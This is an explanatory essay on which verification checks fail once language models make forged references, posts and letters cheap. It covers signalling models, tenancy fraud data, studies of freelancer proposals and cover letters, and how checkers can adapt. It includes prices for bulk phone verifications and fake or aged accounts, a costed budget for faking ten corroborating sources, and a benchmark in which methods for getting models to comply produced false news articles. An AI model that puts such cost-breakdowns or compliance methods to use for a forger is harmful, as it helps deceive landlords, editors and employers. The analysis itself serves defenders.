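# Which verification checks fail when language models make forged corroboration cheap

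## Why many checks depend on faking being costly

A check is any procedure for deciding whether to accept a claim, a document or a person. Banks check income before they lend, universities check school records and newspapers check tips. These checkers rarely see the facts themselves, so they rely on evidence, most of it written, that a liar would have had trouble producing. Language models now write that sort of evidence on request and at almost no cost. Some checks fail as a result, but those that take more than writing to pass still work much as before.

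For example, a landlord who wants to know whether an applicant will pay the rent asks for a letter from the employer, a payslip and a bank statement. None of these proves that the rent will arrive, or even that the job exists. But an applicant without a job used to need a friend willing to lie on the telephone, or the skill to fake headed paper and tax codes. Most people would not go to that trouble for a flat, so the documents were enough for most purposes.

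Faking is cheaper now. In Goodlord's *Tenancy fraud is no joke*, a 2026 analysis of more than a million tenant references, fake employment references rose by 226.6% from 2024 to 2025, then fell modestly in 2026. Goodlord says AI played a major part in the rise and thinks better checking is the more likely reason for the fall. But the company sells referencing and can count only the forgeries it catches, so the fall could also mean that more of them get through. Confirmed fraud of all kinds is still rare, at 2.04 cases per 1,000 references in the second quarter of 2023, 5.51 at the end of 2024 and 2.98 in the second quarter of 2026. It is not new, either. NMHC, an American trade body for apartment owners, surveyed 75 companies for its *Pulse Survey on Operational Impact of Rental Application Fraud and Bad Debt* (2024), and 59 had encountered falsified payslips, employment references or other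 income documents within a year.

### Spence's model of a costly signal

Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal, meaning an act that is informative because it is easier for honest or able people than for others. The classic account is *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which is about an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant will be.

In Spence's example, a member of Group I is worth 1 to the employer and a member of Group II is worth 2. Applicants can acquire an amount of education, y, which is assumed to add nothing to their productivity. Counting money, time and tedium, it costs a Group I member y and a Group II member y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold, y\*, and 1 to everyone else.

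Education short of the threshold or beyond it gains an applicant nothing, so each applicant chooses either none or exactly y\*. A Group I member gets 1 without education and 2 − y\* with it, and so chooses none if y\* is above 1. A Group II member gets 1 without education and 2 − y\*/2 with it, and so chooses education if y\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the groups perfectly. At 1.5, education would leave a less able Group I applicant with 0.5 instead of 1, but it leaves an abler Group II applicant with 1.25. This sorting confirms the employer's belief that education marks ability, although the education taught nobody anything useful.

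This all depends on the difference in cost, which Spence labels "A Critical Assumption". If education cost both groups the same, they would find the same thresholds worth meeting, and the employer would learn nothing from whether an applicant had met one.

Making writing easier can damage a signal by lowering both groups' costs or by narrowing the gap between them. If both costs fall to a tenth of what they were, to 0.1 and 0.05 per unit, the old threshold of 1.5 is useless because everybody clears it, but a threshold between 10 and 20 sorts people as well as before. If the gap also narrows, so that the costs are 0.1 and 0.09, the threshold has to lie between 10 and about 11.1, and the abler applicant must spend at least 0.9 to win a raise of 1. If the two costs become equal, no threshold can separate the groups.

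Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, model workers who can buy AI output that employers cannot tell from the workers' own. Employers can still sort workers, but purchases by the less able raise the standard others must meet to stand out. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able therefore work harder than they did before AI existed. As the price of AI output approaches zero, no worker benefits from standing out. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, assumes that AI saves weaker applicants more effort than stronger ones, so a cover letter separates them less well. Vaccari contrasts the letter with a "hard signal" such as a supervised work trial, where applicants get no help and the difference in effort remains. Both models' conclusions are partly built into their assumptions. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, study the same concern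 with data from a large freelancing site.

A check can also survive long after it stops being informative. Spence describes a stable outcome in which all applicants meet a requirement, whatever their ability, because the employer would assume that anyone who didn't was less able. With groups of equal size, this can happen with any requirement that costs a Group I member less than 0.5. The employer never hires anyone without the credential, and so never discovers that it is uninformative. Landlords who insist on a reference letter could easily be in the same position.

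### When a forgery pays

Education in Spence's model is real, if useless. A forged reference is a lie, and the landlord may spot it, so the forger has one more thing to weigh. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats an offender as someone who commits an offence when its expected benefit exceeds that of spending the same time and resources elsewhere. Becker's offender keeps the proceeds even when convicted. A survey of the economics of crime on FindLaw gives a variant in which only the offender who escapes has the gain, and this suits a check better, since a landlord who spots the forgery does not hand over the keys. Add the cost of making the forgery, suppose a forger who weighs gains and losses evenly, and forging pays when

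(1 − d)G > C + dL

Here G is the gain from passing the check, d is the chance that the checker catches the forgery, L is the penalty if caught, and C is what the forger spends on the attempt. The full forgery cost includes both C and the risk of punishment, which is written separately as dL because a checker can change it separately.

Suppose the gain is 100, the chance of detection is 0.2 and the penalty is 50. The forger then expects to gain 80 and lose 10, so forging is worthwhile whenever C is below 70.

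Suppose that a convincing set of forged references once cost 200 and the forger stood to gain 100. Forging would have lost money even if the landlord never caught anyone, so a landlord who telephoned every employer would have had much the same record of honest tenants as one who filed the letters unread. A check's past success is therefore poor evidence that it can catch anything. Similarly, Spence notes that a borrower could in principle buy a house to impress a lender, but the house would cost far more than the borrower would gain, so lenders can treat home ownership as if it were a fixed fact about the person.

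If the cost of forging, C, falls from 200 to 1, the forger expects a profit of 69 on each attempt and, after a rejection, can try the next landlord for another 1. To restore deterrence, the checker needs a detection rate of at least (G − C)/(G + L) = 99/150 = 0.66. Alternatively, the detection rate can stay at 0.2 if the penalty, L, rises from 50 to 395.

In theory, a checker could deter forgery by raising either the penalty or the detection rate, but in practice the penalty is the weaker deterrent. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a digest of research from the US National Institute of Justice, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the severity of the punishment, partly because offenders know little about the penalties. That research is about policing and prison, so applying it to forged payslips is an inference, but landlords' experience also suggests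 that penalties are a weak deterrent. Under Ground 17 of the *Grounds for Possession of Dwelling-houses let on Assured Tenancies*, part of the housing law of England and Wales, a court may end a tenancy that the landlord granted because of a knowing or reckless false statement. Goodlord reports that possession proceedings can take 15 months or more, during which the tenant may pay nothing. In Bisnow's *Apartment Owners Report Surge In Rental Application Fraud*, American landlords complain of lax enforcement and unidentifiable culprits. If the penalty is effectively zero, the detection rate in the example has to reach 0.99.

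Better detection has a verification cost, which is what the checker must spend to find out whether one item is true. The checker pays it for every applicant, and at about 3 confirmed frauds per 1,000 references, nearly all the money is spent on checking honest ones. Demanding more paperwork raises C for forgers, but it also puts off honest tenants. In Spence's model, a signal has to remain worth sending for the people it is meant to favour.

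The incentive to forge also depends on the gain. Goodlord finds 20 confirmed frauds per 1,000 applications for homes renting above £10,000 a month, against three to six in the mainstream market. Agents may check expensive lets more closely, which would explain some of the difference, but the formula also predicts more fraud where the gain is larger. If G rises from 100 to 300 in the example, forging pays even at the old cost of 200, so references that are adequate for a bedsit can be nearly worthless for a penthouse.

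### What a forger has to spend

A single figure for C hides which parts of forgery cost language models have lowered and which they have barely changed, and that difference matters most to someone running a check.

| Part of forgery cost | In a false tenancy application | Does a language model lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing labour | Composing the letters and answering the agent's follow-up questions | Yes, to almost nothing |
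| Expertise | Knowing how a personnel office words a reference and what belongs on a payslip | Yes, for most ordinary documents |
| Identities | A working telephone number, email address or account for each supposed referee | Only in part: a life story is free, but the accounts are not |
| Elapsed time | A bank account or tenancy that began years ago | Not if somebody else recorded the dates |
| Physical presence or secrets | Turning up in person, or logging in to the real bank account | No |
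| Risk of punishment | Losing the flat, or prosecution | Not the penalty itself, though better forgeries are harder to catch |

Prices for each part differ and keep changing, but the division is fairly stable. It also explains which checks people now fall back on. Cetemen and Ozdenoren mention the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, which moved its session exams into test centres, wherever it had them, from March 2026, citing the security of remote exams. Faking an exam answer at home had become very easy, but sitting an exam in a supervised room still takes a candidate as much effort as it always did.

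The table's last row needs a qualification, because a language model may lower the risk of punishment without any change in the law. A forger who needed a friend to pose as the employer had a witness who might talk. With a language model, the forger can produce the whole correspondence alone.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that many institutions built their procedures when certain proofs were costly to fabricate and therefore informative. Ferrara lists the habits now under strain: recognising a face or a voice, trusting paperwork that looks real, assuming that a human can review the important items, and expecting a correction to reach the people who saw the falsehood. The strain on human review comes mostly from the volume of material rather than the quality of any one forgery, since a clerk who could spot every fake in a pile of fifty documents may miss most of them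 in a pile of five thousand.

### Four families of check, and what independence means

Checks that rely on written evidence fall into four broad types. Effort checks rely on the work behind a letter or application as a sign that its writer is able or serious. Consistency checks test whether the details of a story agree with each other and with the documents, on the theory that lies are hard to keep straight. Multiple-source checks test whether different people or publications report the same thing. Reputation checks rely on a past record, such as years of good reviews or an expert's standing.

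Effort checks are the most vulnerable because they depend almost entirely on writing labour and expertise. Consistency checks depend on much the same things, and Goodlord describes how forgers now satisfy them by submitting a fake employer's reference with a payslip that matches an altered bank statement, which in turn supports an invented work history. Checks that use several sources and checks of reputation can also depend on identities and elapsed time, which makes them less vulnerable if the checker examines those things rather than just counting names.

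The landlord's three matching documents look like corroboration, which is further evidence that supports a claim and appears to come from another source. But the applicant supplied all three, and if the applicant also made them, their agreement is worth no more than the applicant's word.

Sources are independent if they would not make the same error or tell the same lie for a shared reason. They can fail to be independent even when nobody is dishonest. For example, two former colleagues may both give the wrong job title for an applicant because both heard it from the applicant. How much a second source adds to the first depends first on how likely they are to be wrong together.

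Common control is the deliberate case, in which one operator controls sources that look separate. Letting Agent Today's *Agent reveals massive corruption and forgery by tenants on industrial scale* (2024) describes a letting agent who received several applications from seemingly different tenants. They used identical email formats and had switched referees among themselves. Every reference turned out to be fraudulent, and the police became involved. The agent found the network by comparing the applications, and a landlord with only one of them could not have noticed the overlap.

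## Working out what a forgery costs now

Someone who runs a check can estimate in four steps what it would cost to cheat it.

1. List everything the check asks for, leaving out anything that nobody looks at.
2. Price each item for a forger, in the quantity the check needs.
3. Find the dearest item that the forger cannot skip.
4. Compare that item, and then the whole bill, with what the forger stands to gain.

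A check depends on the most expensive item that a forger cannot skip. If that item becomes cheap, the check fails, whereas a minor item can become free without much effect. The total cost is C in the earlier formula for when forging pays. People tend to list too many items at first. For example, a form that asks for a referee's telephone number adds nothing to the total if nobody calls it.

Suppose an American local newspaper hears that a restaurant made its customers ill. An editor finds ten people on X describing it, each in different words and each with an ordinary-looking history of about thirty posts. If that is enough for the editor to run the story, a forger needs ten accounts and about 310 posts to pass the check, including the ten posts about the restaurant.

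### The price of the writing

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated what propaganda posts cost when people wrote them. Press reports put wages at Russian propaganda outfits at $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and quotas at roughly 5 to 25 posts an hour, so each post cost $0.06 to $1.91, with an expected value of $0.44. A model could write one for about $0.01 at 2023 prices. Musser thought most operations would still pay someone to read the output, which limited the saving to about 70%.

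Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. Until September 2023 the site copied other outlets' stories almost word for word, so anyone who searched for a sentence could find the original. Then its operators began rewriting the stories with an OpenAI model, and such searches found nothing. The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period, and survey participants found them no less persuasive. Other changes at the site may have contributed. Output rose far less than the price of writing fell, probably because copying was already nearly free. The operators gained original text, which defeated searches for duplicates, for about the price of copied text.

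Whole articles are also cheap to forge. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of producing false articles with the cost of checking them in *VEX-Bench*. They took 60 topics from recent news on health, politics, public safety, finance, identity groups and the environment. For each topic, they asked seven leading models to invent an article and to distort a real one, using seven methods of getting a model to comply. This made 5,880 attempts, including refusals.

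GPT-5.2 then scored the articles from 1 to 5 on five dimensions of the burden they would place on a fact-checker:

- how many specific, checkable claims the article makes
- how much harm could follow if people believed it
- how authoritative its sources look
- how well it passes for genuine journalism
- how much work it would take to verify

No method led on all five, and the methods refused least often did not always produce the articles that looked hardest to verify. The distorted articles mostly kept real sources and much that was true, so an editor might have to compare one with the original to see what had changed. The invented articles usually named real institutions, but only 2% to 6% of their contact details were real, depending on the model. Calling the listed number is therefore a good first test for invented articles, although a forger can pass it by paying for a working number.

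For the cost comparison, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the articles by searching the web.

| Model that wrote the article | Writing (US cents) | Checking (US cents) | Checking ÷ writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.07 | 16.76 | 15.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.11 | 16.61 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
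| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Overall | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

The ratio of checking cost to writing cost ranges from about 3 to 169, almost entirely because the writing models differ in price. The cost of writing varies 33-fold across the table, while the cost of checking varies only 1.4-fold. The figure of 169 mostly reflects Grok's low price and is little evidence that its articles are harder to check. Web searches, at an assumed 2.5 cents each, make up about two-thirds of the checking bill. If they were free, checking would still cost 4.4 times as much as writing overall, but only 1.4 times as much for Gemini's articles.

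The writing costs leave out refusals and failed attempts. Averaged across models, between 15% and 99.5% of requests avoided a refusal, depending on the method and the task. A forger with a poor method could therefore pay several times the listed price, though that would still be only cents.

The five scores deserve more caution than the costs because they come from a model. Two members of the team scored 100 articles by hand, and Huang and colleagues used half to calibrate the model and the other half to test it. The model's agreement with the two scorers ranged from tentative to reliable by the usual standard. The scores also measure how an article looks before anyone checks it, not whether it is true.

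The cost figures have a different weakness, because they are for an agent's work and not a newsroom's. At an assumed $25 an hour, twenty minutes of a journalist's checking costs $8.33, or 47 times the agent's average bill. The agent also cannot telephone anyone or see private records, so the 18 cents pays for an attempt that often produces no answer. On the other hand, the agent is instructed to pick out 10 to 20 claims per article, and an editor who can reject a story at the first invented source would need far fewer.

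### Does AI make checking cheaper too?

Automation makes checking cheaper too, but the benchmark already accounts for that because its checker is an AI agent. The twelvefold gap is what remains after automation. Other systems are cheaper still. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) uses a small model that takes 79 seconds per claim on a consumer graphics card. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) gave models written guidance drawn from the procedures of the news agency AFP. A cheap model with this guidance beat a more expensive one without it, at about 61% lower cost.

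The main problem with these systems is accuracy. Both teams tested theirs on real claims that professional fact-checkers had already given one of four verdicts. Putta and colleagues got 76.4% right, and Chen and colleagues got between 69% and 77%, depending on the model. But 61% of the claims are false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would score 61%. Stronger models would probably do better than the small or older ones in these tests, but much of the difficulty lies in finding evidence. Chen and colleagues cite earlier systems that scored 54% to 73% when they had to search for evidence and more than 81% when people supplied it. Better search won't find private evidence, such as a doctor's notes that bear on a claim about a restaurant.

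Narrow questions can be much cheaper to check. *HALLMARK* (2026) puts the cost of checking whether a citation is real at a fraction of a cent with simple rule-based tools, and about a hundred times more with language models. It finds the models worth their price mainly where fakes are common or where a person reviews the flagged citations, because otherwise too many of those citations turn out to be genuine.

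The total cost of checking also rises with the number of checkers. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author writes a research paper once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to check it separately. If fifty newsrooms each ran the benchmark's agent on the same false article, they would spend $8.93 in total, while the forger would spend 1.45 cents. Sharing one result would save the newsrooms nearly all of that money.

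Cheaper checking doesn't guarantee that people will be better informed. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) models a sender who decides how much to reveal to people who can pay to inspect the facts. For some ranges of cost, cheaper inspection makes the sender stop revealing anything. People then inspect more often and spend less on it, but end up knowing less. This is possible in theory under particular assumptions, but nobody has shown that it describes newspapers or landlords.

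AI has made checking much cheaper, but on these figures checking an article still costs more than writing one. A checker who tries to match forgers article for article usually can't afford to keep up, and does better with a check that relies on something a forger cannot write.

### What phone numbers and old accounts cost

Most online platforms text a code to a telephone number before they open an account. Sellers with banks of SIM cards supply those codes to people who want accounts in bulk, and the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices daily on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives averages for the year to July 2025:

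| Country of the number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

Japan and Australia are expensive because SIM cards cost more there and buyers must show photo identification. Laws can also cut off supply. Sellers suspended Russian numbers in September 2025 after Russia banned registration by third parties. Prices also vary by platform, averaging $0.10 per verification on X and $1.02 on WhatsApp, where other users can see the number and therefore its country.

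These are asking prices. According to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*, the index weights them by how many verifications each seller has in stock, not by how many it sells. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another, and much of the difference came from virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to block. If the seller charged for failures, a 26-cent verification with a 21% success rate would cost $1.24 per verified account. However, one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so a forger may not have needed five numbers to create a person who appears on five of them.

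Ready-made accounts can be even cheaper. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, found average prices of 0.8 euro cents per account on Instagram, 1.3 on X and 71.5 on the Russian network VKontakte. Five weeks after the researchers bought likes and comments, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts that supplied them, up from 13% in 2024. X removed 82% and TikTok 4%. If X removed a forger's accounts at the same rate, the forger would have to buy about 56 to have ten left after five weeks, though accounts that post quietly probably last longer than those that sell likes in bulk.

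A forger who cannot backdate an account can buy an old one. Older accounts cost more because new ones attract more suspicion. In DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), a security company's survey of shops that sell accounts, one shop charged $9 for a new X account and $20 for an old one, or $95 for five old ones. Another shop offered three-month-old Gmail accounts for 6.6 yuan, less than a dollar.

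Buying an audience adds much more to the cost. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, found 38,253 accounts on sale, at median asking prices of $14 on Facebook, $17 on X, $298 on Instagram, $755 on TikTok and $759 on YouTube. Real followers seem to cost more than fake ones. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found that the median price per thousand subscribers in some categories on one marketplace was well above the $16.52 earlier researchers had found for artificial followers. Sellers may not get what they ask, and both studies found some wildly inflated listings.

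### A budget for ten sources

These prices are enough for a rough bill for the restaurant story.

| Item | Before language models | After | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310 short posts | $136.40 | $3.10 | Price per post from Musser; number of posts assumed |
| Ten new American accounts | $2.60 | $2.60 | Price from the University of Cambridge; assumed the same in both periods |
| Five hours running the accounts | $27.35 | $27.35 | Midpoint of the wages in Musser; hours assumed |
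| **Total** | **$166.35** | **$33.05** | |
| Total with ten old accounts instead | $353.75 | $220.45 | Price from DomainTools; assumed the same in both periods |

The bill holds only if every verification works and the accounts are still active when the editor looks. Its prices come from different years and countries, so the totals are only rough estimates. The "before" column is particularly uncertain because Musser gives a range of prices per post, which puts the first total anywhere from about $49 to $622.

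For a forgery that uses new accounts, writing used to make up 82% of the cost. The check relied on the labour of writing 310 posts, though the editor may have thought it relied on ten witnesses. Writing is now 9% of the cost, and the largest cost is the operator's time, which is a guess and may not last. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built software that registered accounts automatically on four platforms. If software did all the remaining work at negligible cost, the forgery would cost $5.70.

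When a forger uses old accounts, the accounts are the largest expense, as they were before language models. Suppose a rival restaurant would gain $100 from the story, and ignore the chance of getting caught. Using the central figures, a forgery with ten new accounts cost more than $100 before language models and costs less than that now, while one with ten old accounts still costs more.

That holds only if the forger uses the accounts once. If the forger reuses them for ten false stories, the old accounts cost $19 a story, and the total cost per story falls below $50. Checking an account's age therefore protects the editor only if a forger who is caught loses the account. Five days after Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of fake accounts, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them.

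## Judging people by the effort in their writing

The forger in the restaurant example had to buy accounts as well as posts, but someone who wants a better cover letter needs only the writing, which is now almost free. This is a problem for anyone who treats a text tailored to a particular reader as evidence about its author. Employers do this with cover letters, clients with freelancers' proposals, universities with admission essays and funders with grant applications. *AI maakt solliciteren makkelijker, maar matching moeilijker* (Wicker, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 figures showing that 94% of Dutch firms rely on CVs to screen applicants and 80% on letters.

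The economist Judd Kessler explains in Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* that a good cover letter used to be evidence of both ability and interest. Few people would spend hours applying for a job they didn't much want.

An applicant who uses a language model may be both able and keen, and every statement in the letter may be true. But a weaker or less interested applicant can now send much the same letter, and the employer can't tell them apart.

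### Freelancers' proposals before and after ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where clients post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million proposals for them. They compared jobs posted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with those posted afterwards.

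To measure tailoring, they had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five were about the job, such as whether the freelancer had read the post closely and understood how hard the task was. The other four covered skills, experience, English and tone. The job-specific questions counted double. A proposal scored zero on all five of them if it was almost identical to another by the same freelancer. The total could reach 18. On a test sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

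The measure of effort was the time between a freelancer's first click on the job and the arrival of the proposal. Before ChatGPT, the average was 1.47 minutes and the median was 42 seconds. The effort that clients rewarded was therefore very small, but it was enough to separate freelancers who had read the post from those who had pasted a standard reply.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Clients rewarded the job-specific qualities of a proposal, while the other four qualities made no clear difference. From late March 2024, the same difference in tailoring helped as much as a $14.85 price cut.

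Clients had good reason to care less about tailoring. In the earlier period, hired freelancers whose proposals were one standard deviation more tailored were about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, the relationship was not detectable. The later sample has only 1,659 hires, but that is enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one. Clients who still paid extra for tailoring were apparently paying for information it no longer provided, much as Spence's employers can keep demanding a credential that everyone has.

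Time spent on a proposal still predicted good work almost as well as before, but clients can't see that time and had been inferring it from the text. In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and those that took longer tended to score lower. The site could start showing clients the time spent, but freelancers would soon learn to inflate it by leaving the page open.

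### The simulated market and the real one

Galdin and Silbert used the records from before ChatGPT to estimate each freelancer's ability and the lowest price each could afford to charge. They then simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information, so clients see only prices and visible traits such as reputation and country. In that market, clients hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

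Nobody has observed a shift of this size. The simulation gives clients no new way to judge ability. Part of the effect also arises because more capable freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they lose out when competition is mostly about price. The total loss is small, at about 1% of the combined gains to clients and freelancers. Clients gain slightly, because they pay less for the weaker work.

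Real clients did find another way to judge freelancers. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the site's writing tool using 5.8 million proposals from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring more simply, by how much a proposal's distinctive words overlapped with those in the job post. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations, and freelancers who had previously tailored least benefited most from having access to it.

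After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the client) weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for those written without it, though some of the second group may have used ChatGPT instead. Even so, freelancers who wrote their proposals themselves probably benefited less from tailoring them than before, because clients couldn't be sure who had written their own. Clients who had hired before the launch discounted tailoring more than those who had not.

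Meanwhile, the link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score grew 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues say this may favour established freelancers over newcomers. They found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages, though five months may be too short to see one. The simulation could still be right, since the same number of jobs can go to different people. The finding suggests that the early harm fell on particular freelancers rather than on the market as a whole.

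Some signs of effort remained. Most freelancers sent the tool's drafts with little or no editing, but the proposals a freelancer spent longer editing were more likely to win a job offer. This compares proposals by the same freelancer, so the difference isn't simply due to better freelancers editing more, though people may well edit more carefully when the job suits them.

### What recruiters can and cannot tell

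A freelance proposal takes a minute or two to write, while a cover letter for a permanent job can take an hour. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues tested these longer letters with 137 students at two Dutch universities in spring 2024. Each student had an hour to write to one of four large firms, including Philips and PwC. The researchers let one group use ChatGPT 3.5 and blocked it for the other. Two recruiters from each firm then graded the letters without knowing that there were two groups.

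ChatGPT 3.5 raised the average grade of students' cover letters by 0.22 standard deviations, though the statistical evidence for this gain is weak. The weakest letters improved most. Recruiters were not clearly more willing to interview the students who had used it. It mainly improved the opening and closing paragraphs, while recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's reasons for wanting the job. The model is now very old, and a newer one could probably do better at writing clearly and explaining those reasons.

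In a second experiment, 401 other recruiters graded letters from a set of twelve. The researchers told one group that ChatGPT had helped with some of the letters and asked them to say which. That group was right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

Another group of recruiters knew exactly which letters ChatGPT had helped with. They did not mark those letters down, but they gave higher grades to strong letters written without help and were keener to interview their writers. Only four of the twelve letters were strong, so oddities of a particular letter could explain some of this. If the result holds more widely, unaided writing is still valuable to an employer who knows it is unaided.

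The recruiters could know this only because the researchers had controlled the students' computers. An employer who asks applicants whether they used AI, and rewards those who say no, gives those who used it a reason to lie.

### When AI makes writing more informative

On Freelancer.com and in the Dutch experiment, AI helped weaker writers most, which made people harder to tell apart. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that AI can also make people easier to tell apart. The effect depends on whether the people who gain most from AI are the ones the evaluator is looking for.

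A simple version of their model has two types of applicant, experts and novices, in equal numbers. Each writes a pitch. Experts get one point for expertise and novices get none. Everyone also has an even chance of an extra point through luck. The evaluator sees only the total, but knows how AI affects each type.

| Who gets an extra point from AI | Novices score | Experts score | Evaluator guesses right |
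|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | 75% |
| Everyone | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 75% |
| Novices only | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 50% |
| Experts only | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 100% |

Without AI, a pitch that scores 0 must come from a novice and one that scores 2 must come from an expert. Half of all pitches score 1, and the evaluator can only guess which kind of person wrote them. If AI adds a point to every score, the evaluator can allow for it and judge as well as before. If AI adds a point only to novices' scores, the scores no longer help to tell the two groups apart. If it adds a point only to experts' scores, the evaluator can identify everyone correctly.

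In the full model, AI also helps some people more than others for reasons unrelated to expertise, which has the same effect as extra luck. Accuracy therefore improves only if the benefit from AI is strongly related to expertise. In theory, the relationship could run in either direction. If novices gained far more than experts, evaluators could learn to treat a brilliant pitch as a bad sign, but the researchers think this is unlikely in practice.

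A 2023 experiment tested the idea with 343 people who wrote pitches as job candidates or entrepreneurs. Each wrote for a field they had worked in and one they had not, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with relevant experience estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. These evaluators knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with.

In the headline result, ChatGPT increased the uncertainty in evaluators' estimates by 4% and their squared errors, measured on a logarithmic scale, by 9%. On an ordinary average, squared errors rose by only about 1%, which could easily be chance. The evaluators also had little accuracy to lose. Even without ChatGPT, their average squared error was 0.30, worse than the 0.25 they would have had by answering "50%" for every writer. The small loss is therefore weak evidence of what happens to a check that used to work well.

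Among writers from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped novices more than experts, and errors rose by about 19% on the logarithmic scale. Among writers from other countries, it helped experts more, and errors fell by about 16%. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that getting a good pitch out of ChatGPT takes some command of English, and that experts abroad at least know the English vocabulary of their own field. The difference between the two groups was not clear in the measure of uncertainty, and it may shrink as models get better at other languages.

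An expert who spends a minute with a language model may still ask for better things and catch more of its mistakes than a novice would, so some written tests of ability may still work. Writing is much less likely to remain a good test of interest, because anyone can spare a minute.

None of these experiments covered admission essays or grant applications, so any conclusion about them is an extrapolation. Galdin and Silbert cite earlier research in which essays were important in showing college applicants' quality, so admissions offices probably have useful evidence to lose. Grants are a little different because the funder is partly paying for the plan itself. A good plan is still good if a model helped write it, but it is weaker evidence that the applicant could carry it out.

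### What to ask for instead

The evaluators in the pitch experiment also said how much they would pay for better evidence, such as a background check or market research. The average was $39.37 when ChatGPT had helped with the pitch and $37.27 when it had not, though they didn't have to pay anything. An employer or funder has several options, but all of them put some burden on honest applicants.

| Replacement | Evidence of | Cost to honest applicants | Does AI help undermine it? |
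|---|---|---|---|
| Short paid trial | Ability at the actual work | A few hours, partly made up for by the pay | Yes, if nobody supervises it and a model can do the whole task |
| Live task | Ability without outside help | Travel, a fixed appointment and nerves | Hardly at all in person, but more over video |
| Record of finished work | Past ability | Little for established people, but newcomers have no record | Yes for samples, but much less if a past client confirms the work |
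| Limited "first choice" signals | Interest | Having to choose, and perhaps choosing badly | No, if each person gets only one set |

**Paid trials.** Vaccari assumes that employers can offer only limited supervised trial time, and a short trial may not deter weaker applicants. If being taken for a strong applicant is worth $100 and a weaker applicant values the effort of the trial at $60, that applicant still gains by completing it, unless the employer also asks for something else. In the model, longer trials can reveal some weaker applicants while others still pass as strong. Real trials should work better, because the employer also sees the quality of the work, but no field data support the model.

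Paying every applicant for a trial would also be too expensive for small jobs. After ChatGPT's release, clients on Freelancer.com seriously considered about 17 proposals per job, and the average winning bid was $108. Paying all 17 freelancers $20 for a trial would cost $340, about three times the price of the job. Three trials would cost $60, but the client would first need some other way to choose the three. For small jobs, it makes more sense to hire one person for the first stage and stop there if the work is poor. The site already lets clients divide a job into stages and pay for each separately.

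If people will use AI in the job, the trial should allow it, since the employer wants to know what they can do with it. The task has to include something that a model can't do alone, such as questioning a client who has given vague instructions. Otherwise every applicant will hand in much the same good answer, and the employer will be no more able to tell them apart than by their cover letters, even though the trial costs more.

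**Live tasks.** Cowgill and colleagues asked people in the hiring setting which other evidence they preferred, and the most common answer was an interview. Live tasks test ability, provided the applicant is really the one doing them. Kessler also recommends time spent in person as a sign of interest, because nobody can spend the same hour having coffee with two employers. But that hour is much easier to spare for someone who lives nearby and has no children to collect from school. In Spence's terms, the signal then separates people by their circumstances as well as by how much they want the job.

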